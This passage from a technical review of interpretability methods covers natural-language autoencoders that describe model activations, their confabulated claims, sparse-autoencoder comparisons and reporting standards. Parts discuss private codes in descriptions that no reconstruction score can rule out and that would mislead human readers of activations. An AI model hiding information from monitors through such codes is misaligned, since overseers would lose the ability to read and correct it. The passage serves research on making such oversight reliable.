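| Explained variance after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended with almost the same explained variance, but one's descriptions contained less than a tenth as many plausible claims as the other's. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. The ordinary NLA's descriptions also became less plausible as its score improved.

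Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of false text. In another version, every summary initially ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, but this sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. A sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. The reward does not train the verbaliser to drop false claims that vary with the activation, because these can help the reconstructor.

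The experimenters offer two explanations for the false-start NLA's high score. One is that a few true details are enough to produce it. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and an NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes that word, still reached an explained variance of 0.67. The other is that the false claims follow a pattern. If false descriptions of recipes usually mentioned dogs, the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" indicates a recipe.

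In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction, though this is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter. The reconstruction score changed little under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend mainly on the general subject. In small artificial models with known contents, Dingeto also found private codes, which are false phrases that the reconstructor relied on. They appeared in all five standard training runs, and a separately trained reconstructor depended on them much less.

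Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced explained variance only slightly. That test can detect a code that depends on the exact wording, but it would miss a code in which "dogs" means a recipe, because the French text would still mention dogs.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such a code. Suppose we swap "dog" and "cat" in every description and swap them back before the reconstructor reads the text. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the swapped descriptions would learn the wrong animal.

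Denamganaï also measured what a reader can learn from released NLAs. For each conversation, a language model had to pick a true account over alternatives containing one or two false claims. Scores were scaled so that 0% matched the accuracy reached with shuffled evidence and 100% meant a perfect ranking. With the NLA's description, the model scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92–100% with the transcript. Readers of the Qwen descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation a description came from, scoring at least 58%. Reconstruction rewards this kind of identification, and Šekrst and Geld argue that text can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

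The plausibility figures may not carry over to larger models. The false-start experiment covered one small, fairly old model and used only 20,000 documents, and the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more accurate claims about themes even though its explained variance was only about 0.61. Denamganaï's proof does not depend on model size.

### Early attempts to change the reward

Longer training with the standard reward does not reliably solve the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that NLAs for Qwen3-8B soon got better at revealing a text's historical period and the methods used to solve mathematics problems, but both abilities then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

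To reduce confabulation, they also added a language-model judge that rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones. Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged, which is a safe way to avoid false claims. Using it only for the final 50 steps made the claims substantially more accurate and did little harm on most other tests, although the NLA became less sensitive to concepts artificially added to the activations. The judge can check only claims that the text can confirm or refute, so the gain in accuracy may not extend to claims about the model's reasoning.

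Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task itself. The standard reward can fail to credit an informative description because the best single guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose four activations, pointing north, south, east and west, are equally likely. The description "east or west" rules out half of them, but the average is zero with or without it, so the lowest possible error stays at 2 and the description gets no reward.

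In Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and learns to remove the noise, as a diffusion model does. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" earns a reward because it rules out north and so identifies the direction as east. The table shows the share of claims that the text doesn't support, and how accurately a language model could classify the text from the description alone.

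| Model | Unsupported claims: standard | Unsupported claims: Flow-NLA | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The result is promising, but most claims still lacked support, and the new reward does not measure whether they are true either. Changing the reward can also fail to help. Dingeto rewarded a verbaliser for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate audit found no improvement, because the verbaliser had mostly rearranged its sentences.

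### Whose knowledge the description contains

A verbaliser's true statement may come from what the verbaliser learned in training instead of from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests this with two methods that predate NLAs. Information is privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its input and output. The two methods are Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a language model's processing of a prompt, usually without further training, and LIT, which trains a language model to answer questions about activations.

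On questions such as which currency a country uses, the researchers compared LIT and Patchscopes with a baseline that saw only the input text and the question. With Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.64 for the baseline, 0.64 for LIT and 0.38 for Patchscopes. With Ministral 8B, the figures were 0.68, 0.61 and 0.27, respectively. LIT does not see the text, so it must at least get the subject of the question, such as the country, from the activations. It can then supply the currency itself, so a correct answer does not show that the model under study knew it. In another test, the researchers first recovered the input text from the activations and then answered the questions from the recovered text. This worked about as well as LIT on three of the six question types.

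To separate the verbaliser's own knowledge from that of the model under study, the researchers trained the model under study on biographies of invented people that the verbaliser had not seen. The table shows how accurately the verbaliser identified each person's country of origin.

| Biographies | Text-only baseline | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Countries shuffled among the names | 0.02 | 0.03 |
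| Invented names and countries | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT did well only when the answer could be guessed from a name. With the shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the facts the studied model had learned. The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret. In a larger version of this dataset, with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the activations was right only 18–38% of the time, so the activations may not have contained much of this knowledge in a readable form.

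The reverse test is clearer. The researchers taught the invented facts to the verbaliser and applied it to a model that had never learned them. LIT still gave the right answer 12–45% of the time. The lower scores could be luck, but 45% is well above chance.

They also used Ministral to read Llama's activations through LIT. Accuracy was between 0.00 and 0.20, compared with 0.41 to 0.84 when Llama read its own. Using a verbaliser from an unrelated model is therefore not yet a practical way to avoid shared knowledge.

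An NLA's verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, so the two share most of their knowledge. In the audit of Haiku 3.5, the NLA started from the altered model, so it had implicit knowledge of the supposed scoring flaws. A description that mentioned these flaws could correctly reflect what the model had learned even if the model was not using that knowledge at that token.

NLA descriptions can still reveal information that a model fails to report when asked about the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blog author's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the questions, it guessed more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues.

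NLA descriptions leave out other information that the activations contain. Denamganaï found that a simple classifier could tell from an activation whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, yet the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Returning similar inputs instead of a description

Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025), in *InverseScope*, avoid descriptions altogether. Their method returns a set of inputs whose activations are close to the target h, with probability

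P(x; h) ∝ k(d(Φ(x), h)/ε).

Here d is a distance, ε sets how close the activations must be, and k decreases as the distance grows. If the activation for "John is a doctor" is close to those for "Mary is a doctor" and "Alice is a doctor", it probably encodes the profession but not the name. The feature consistency rate is the share of returned inputs that match the original on a given feature. Bordes and colleagues used similar reasoning when they looked for what stayed the same across RCDM's pictures.

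Random sentences almost never produce a close match, so Luo and colleagues trained a small language model to generate candidates from the activation. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. Only 3.5% of the generated sentences fell outside the permitted distance, compared with 10.2% for an earlier method. The parts of the model that most consistently encoded the recipient's name were those that previous research had found to control which name it writes.

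The returned sentences do not describe the model's thoughts, and anyone can run them through the model to measure how close their activations are to the original activation. Checking an NLA description this way requires a trained reconstructor.

The set of inputs still depends on a prior. Luo and colleagues drew the sentences for each task from a limited collection, often built from templates. If every template is in the past tense, every returned sentence will be too, even if the activation does not encode tense. A feature with two equally common values would have a consistency rate of about 50% even if the activation does not encode it.

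InverseScope currently works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens, and a person has to propose the features to test. It would have been poorly suited to finding the unexpected references to Russian in Claude's activations, because someone would first have had to include Russian speakers in the possible inputs.

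## Testing, reporting and reconciling different pictures

Two decoders can describe the same vector differently because their priors differ on something the vector doesn't determine, or because one of them has failed. No single test distinguishes all the possibilities.

### The disagreement problem

Researchers have studied a similar problem with feature-attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input, such as a word or pixel, contributed to a prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The researchers then compared six methods. When a network classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11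 most important words.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they dealt with such conflicts. In 86% of responses, people either followed an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of these conflicts are only apparent. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that the methods often measure different things. One method may compare a photograph with a black image and another with a blurred copy, so their scores should differ. Sarpong and Commey propose counting a difference as a real disagreement only after checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, use the same reference image, treat missing features alike and have small approximation errors. *GRANITE* (2026) also defines disagreement narrowly, and searches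 for regions of the input space where explanations agree.

Similar checks help when comparing two decoders. Both should receive the same vector from the same layer, rescaled in the same way, and the researcher should know what kind of output each one produces. If one returns an average and the other a sample, a brownish bird from the first and a red bird from the second may both be correct. Running each decoder with several random seeds shows how much its pictures vary.

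### What each test can establish

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding | A large error means the picture does not match the vector | Which matching input the network received, and whether adversarial noise caused the match |
| Null signal | How well the decoder scores without information | Whether a particular detail came from the vector |
| Randomly initialised encoder | Whether a result depends on the network's training | Whether the decoder reads the trained network correctly |
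| Known inputs | Whether the decoder can show a feature that the vector encodes | Whether it can do so for unfamiliar inputs |
| New training data for the decoder | Which details follow the prior | Whether the vector encodes something that both versions omit |
| Intervention on the network | Whether the network uses some information | Whether it encodes information that it does not use |

The re-encoding check accepts any picture whose vector is within a set tolerance of the target, so it cannot detect a bird's wrong colour if changing the colour moves the vector by less than that tolerance. Adversarial noise can also pass, as it did with the ordinary CLIP encoder. Wu and colleagues count an input as a valid decoding only if it also comes from the data distribution, which excludes the noise but still admits every realistic input with the same vector. A researcher can test for noise by blurring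 or shifting the picture slightly before re-encoding it, because the noise often depends on exact pixel values. Text decoders have a related weakness, because false descriptions can reconstruct a vector well.

For null signals, Zhang and colleagues propose a measure in their review of imagined pictures. If E is the decoder's average score, the share of its above-chance performance that depends on the signal is

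(E_real − E_null) / (E_real − E_chance).

Suppose a decoder identifies the right image 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy falls to 52% when the signals are swapped for ones from other categories, and to 74% when they are swapped for ones from other images in the same category. The first swap removes 0.28/0.30 = 93% of the above-chance accuracy, and the second removes 0.06/0.30 = 20%. Nearly all of the above-chance accuracy therefore depends on the signal, but most of it reflects only the category. These controls must repeat every step of the original procedure, including selection, because choosing the best of five pictures made even shuffled brain data look informative.

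Comparison with a randomly initialised encoder shows whether a result depends on what the network learned. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends rejecting an explanation of a network's mechanism if it still holds after researchers randomise the weights. That rule is too strict for decoded pictures, because an untrained network's vectors still carry information about the input. An accurate picture decoded from those vectors shows only that the network can preserve that information without training.

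A researcher can test a decoder on vectors from photographs with known contents, or on an artificial network with a known mechanism. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* suggests Tracr, which compiles a written program into a transformer, and recommends that methods recover such a mechanism before anyone applies them to an opaque model. Success on an artificial network is limited evidence, since a trained network may store features less neatly. Failure is often more informative. If a decoder cannot show a colour that a vector certainly encodes, the colour's absence from its pictures of other vectors is little evidence that those vectors don't encode it.

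Retraining the same decoder on different data shows which details depend on the decoder's prior. If the decoder samples well, the researcher can also estimate the likelihood ratio by dividing the odds of a detail in the samples by its odds in the training data. But two datasets can have the same gap. For example, if neither contains birds in flight, both versions of the decoder will probably show perched birds whatever the vector encodes.

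In an intervention, researchers change some activations and measure the effect on the network's output. If there is no effect, the network may not use the information in those activations, or it may hold another copy elsewhere. An effect shows that the network is sensitive to the change, but the edit may have produced activations that never occur in normal use.

### When agreement is weak evidence

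Agreement between decoders is stronger evidence about what a vector contains when they would be unlikely to agree without information from the vector. Suppose two decoders each generate one independent sample, and both samples show a red bird. If the vector determines that the bird is red, working decoders will always agree on red. If it contains nothing about colour, how often they agree depends on their training data.

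| Red birds in the decoders' training data | Chance of two red birds without colour information | Likelihood ratio for "red" over "no information" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 50% and 50% | 25% | 4 |
| 90% and 10% | 9% | 11 |

Agreement between decoders with opposite priors is therefore about nine times as strong as agreement between decoders that share a strong prior for red. If two decoders always return the most probable colour and both learned from mostly red birds, their agreement on red is even less informative. Both will show red even without any colour information, so the ratio is one.

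Shared objectives cause a similar problem. Two decoders trained on pixel error may both blur the same eye, but their agreement does not show that the encoder discarded the eye's detail. In Krishna and colleagues' study, plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs often disagreed strongly. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over noisy copies of the input, while Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients both multiply gradients by input values. Given these similar calculations, the agreement within each pair is largely what we would expect.

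Researchers can also train a network so that different explanations of it agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as a setting that developers can control. Someone who later compared explanations of such a network could mistake agreement produced by training for independent confirmation.

### A red bird and a green bird

Suppose an encoder turns a photograph of a bird into a vector h. From h, decoder A draws a red bird, and decoder B draws a green bird with the same shape and pose. When the two pictures are re-encoded, each resulting vector is within 10% of the typical distance between two unrelated photographs' vectors from h. Both decoders are meant to return samples. A was trained on birds that were 80% red and 20% green, and B on birds that were 20% red and 80% green.

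The two pictures are weak evidence about whether h encodes colour. If h contains no colour information, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that working decoders will produce a red bird from A and a green bird from B. If h doubles the odds that the bird is green, the chance is 59%. If h makes it almost certain that the bird is green but A doesn't use that information, the chance is 80%.

The researcher can learn more by recolouring the original photograph to make otherwise identical red and green versions, then encoding both. Suppose their vectors differ by 4% on the same scale. Both decoded pictures could then pass a 10% check even if one had the wrong colour. A narrower check would measure the re-encoding error along the direction that separates red birds from green ones. If the two vectors are identical, the encoding doesn't capture the colour change and no decoder could recover it.

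The next step is to decode each vector many times. In this table, "weakly encoded" means the vector doubles the odds of the photograph's colour, and "strongly encoded" means it multiplies them by 99.

| Explanation | Red pictures from A: red photo, green photo | Red pictures from B: red photo, green photo |
|---|---|---|
| Colour not encoded | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |
| Colour weakly encoded, priors differ | 89%, 67% | 33%, 11% |
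| Colour strongly encoded, A failed | 80%, 80% | 96%, 0.3% |

If h weakly encodes colour, both decoders respond to the change, and dividing out their priors gives the same factor. For the green photograph, A's red-to-green odds fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and B's from 1:4 to 1:8. The vector therefore doubles the odds of green for both decoders, even though A usually draws red and B usually draws green. With 100 samples for each photograph, the 22-point difference between A's results for the photographs is about four standard errors. With ten samples each, the difference is only slightly more than one standard error, so the researcher could easily miss it.

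If A failed, only B's pictures change with the photograph's colour. Vectors from other birds of known colour would show whether A always ignores colour or failed only in this case. Retraining A on B's data would show whether A follows its prior. If A then drew green birds 80% of the time for both photographs, it would still be ignoring the vector. A possible cause is a loss that barely penalises colour errors.

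The pattern for "not encoded" could also appear if both decoders failed. To check, the researcher can train a simple classifier to predict colour from the vectors of many recoloured birds, with equal numbers of each colour, and test it on birds it has not seen. High accuracy would show that the encoder retains colour. Chance accuracy would suggest that it doesn't, though a simple classifier can miss information stored in a complicated form.

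If most birds with a certain beak are red, the encoder might reveal the likely colour through the beak even if it ignores the feathers. Testing with recoloured pairs would miss this indirect evidence, which a test on unaltered photographs could detect.

Finally, the researcher can intervene to test whether the network uses the colour, by copying the green version's activations at this layer into the network while it processes the red version. If the predicted species changes, the activations encode something about colour, and the network uses it. If the prediction stays the same, all three explanations remain possible, because the network may identify the species by shape alone.

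### Two dictionaries with different latents

In the earlier example of a plane, one dictionary described the points with east and north latents, and the other described the same points with north-east and north-west latents. For a point 3 units east and 4 units north, removing the east latent subtracts (3, 0). In the other dictionary, removing the north-east latent subtracts (3.5, 3.5), and removing the north-west latent subtracts (−0.5, 0.5). Neither equals (3, 0), and no fixed weighting of the two would match the effect of removing the east latent at every point. But removing both latents subtracts (3, 4) in either dictionary.

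It is therefore better to start by comparing the subspaces that groups of latents span, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for unstable latents. The overlap should be measured against a random baseline. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random subspace of 460 dimensions captures, on average, about 60% of the squared length of any vector, so an overlap of 60% would be no better than chance. If the overlap is well above the baseline, the researcher can remove the corresponding group from each dictionary and compare the effects on the network's output. If the effects match, the groups make the same contribution to the output, even if the dictionaries divide it into latents differently.

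Single latents come last. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from one SAE and its closest match from another, and compared the resulting changes in an image encoder's output. If these changes are δ_A and δ_B, the error is

Σ‖δ_B − δ_A‖² / Σ‖δ_A‖²,

with both sums taken over the same images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects was no more than half the size of the first.

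| Encoder and layer | Latents in each SAE | Average active latents | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

Li chose the threshold of 0.25, but the order of the three settings was the same at stricter and looser values. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, so the passes were not chance matches.

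Similar directions are not enough, because two latents can point the same way but activate on different parts of an image. Li also compares what each latent adds at the edited layer, with the error

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the similarity of the activation patterns and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If c is 0.95 and r is 1 but ρ is 0.7, the error is 0.67 and the pair fails despite its nearly identical directions. In one check, Li kept every latent's direction but reassigned the rules for when each latent is active. None of the 640 pairs passed, although each had a cosine of 1.

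This comparison takes less compute than the output test and predicted its results well, with between 23 and 34 mistakes among 2,560 pairs in each setting. But it cannot fully replace that test. On a fresh set of images, one pair had an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output, so the rest of the network had amplified a small difference.

Li also tried replacing a latent with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. For latents without a close match, the replacement passed for at most 11 pairs in any setting, out of 544 to 2,048. Simple splitting of one latent into several therefore doesn't explain most of these failures. The latents could still share a subspace, since fixed weights also fail in the plane. The results cover only L1 SAEs trained on 4,000 images per setting, so pass rates may differ for language models or other sparsity rules.

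### One correct decomposition or several

Sometimes more than one explanation passes the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a given set of criteria. They trained a network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and was small enough to search exhaustively for subnetworks, called circuits, that compute XOR on their own.

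The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as a series of logic gates in 536 ways. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms. Interventions therefore did not single out one explanation, even though every part of the network could be inspected.

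Making the hidden layers wider increased the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, so networks that use their capacity more fully may have fewer competing interpretations. But *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports many different circuits for one task in a larger model, GPT-2 small, when researchers vary the search settings.

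Many researchers still hope to find one correct decomposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". One reason to want a unique answer is that, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, explanations that fit the observed data equally well can give very different predictions for new data. An auditor who chose among them arbitrarily might expect a model to behave safely in a situation where it does not.

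*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a network has a unique decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the only real one. Williams and colleagues think the best way to divide a network likewise depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to control a model's output may need different parts from someone who wants to detect deception. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume one dictionary size must be right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly treats features, circuits and the activity of populations of neurons as compatible descriptions at different scales.

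This pluralism does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who describe explanations that conflict despite having the same purpose and level of detail. One response is to accept any explanation that allows good prediction and control. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits produced by different defensible analyses are not functionally interchangeable, so the choice between explanations can still have practical consequences.

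Accepting several decompositions is most justified when they lead to the same predictions about every intervention relevant to the purpose. The two pairs of directions in a plane meet this standard if the researcher changes only the plane as a whole. If the purpose is to remove one direction and leave the other alone, the dictionaries lead to different predictions, and an experiment can show which is more useful. In the bird example, by contrast, whether the vector changes the odds of red and green for a given set of photographs does not depend on the purpose.

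Some disputes also arise because "feature" can mean different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings: a neuron, a direction, a dictionary element or part of a circuit. Williams and colleagues distinguish what a network represents, such as the colour red, from the internal component that represents it. Two dictionaries could both indicate that a layer represents red and differ only in which directions represent it.

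### What to report

To judge a disagreement, readers need to know which choices produced each picture. The table labels an item "usual" if research papers normally include it, "proposed" if it appears in a published checklist or set of guidelines, and "inference" if the recommendation follows from the experiments and examples above but not from an established standard.

| What to report | Reason | Standing |
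|---|---|---|
| Layer and preprocessing | Rescaling or averaging can remove information before decoding | Layer usual; full preprocessing an inference |
| Decoder, including its starting weights | Architecture acts as a prior, and shared starting weights can make separate runs look stable | Architecture usual; starting weights an inference |
| Training data, including the proportions of important categories | Readers need the proportions to divide out the prior | Source usual; proportions an inference |
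| Loss and the weight of each term | The loss favours an average, a most probable answer or a sample | Usual |
| Sparsity rule and average number of active latents | Both affect which features a dictionary merges, splits or drops | Usual |
| Seeds and variation between them | A result from one run may not recur | Proposed |
| Number of samples | A small sample can hide a real shift in probabilities | Proposed |
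| Selection rule | Choosing pictures by their similarity to the original adds outside information | Proposed |
| Controls and their scores | A good score may require no information from the vector | Proposed |
| Features that only one decoder showed | They may reveal invented detail in one decoder or erasure in the other | Inference |

Several recent proposals cover what researchers should report. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist for attribution studies includes seeds, uncertainty, sanity checks and any smoothing or recolouring of the displayed result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* calls for enough detail about data, code, thresholds and interventions for an auditor to recompute the results. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

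Zhang and colleagues propose a ten-item checklist for work on imagined pictures. Under one item, researchers should fix the number of samples and the selection rule before evaluation, and choose the displayed examples at random. The team applied the checklist to ten published studies, and none reported every applicable item in a form that readers could check. Of the six studies that produced images, three met the item on samples and selection in full and two in part. Only one of the ten fully reported a null control, and none reported whether the generator could recover an image from its true features. Several of the studies predate the concerns behind these items, so the results reflect reporting habits more than the quality of the research.

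The last item in the table needs numbers as well as example pictures. For the bird, a researcher could report that A drew 67 red birds in 100 samples after training on 80% red birds, that B drew 11 in 100 after training on 20%, and that both results imply the vector roughly doubles the odds of green. A reader could not work this out from one red picture and one green one.
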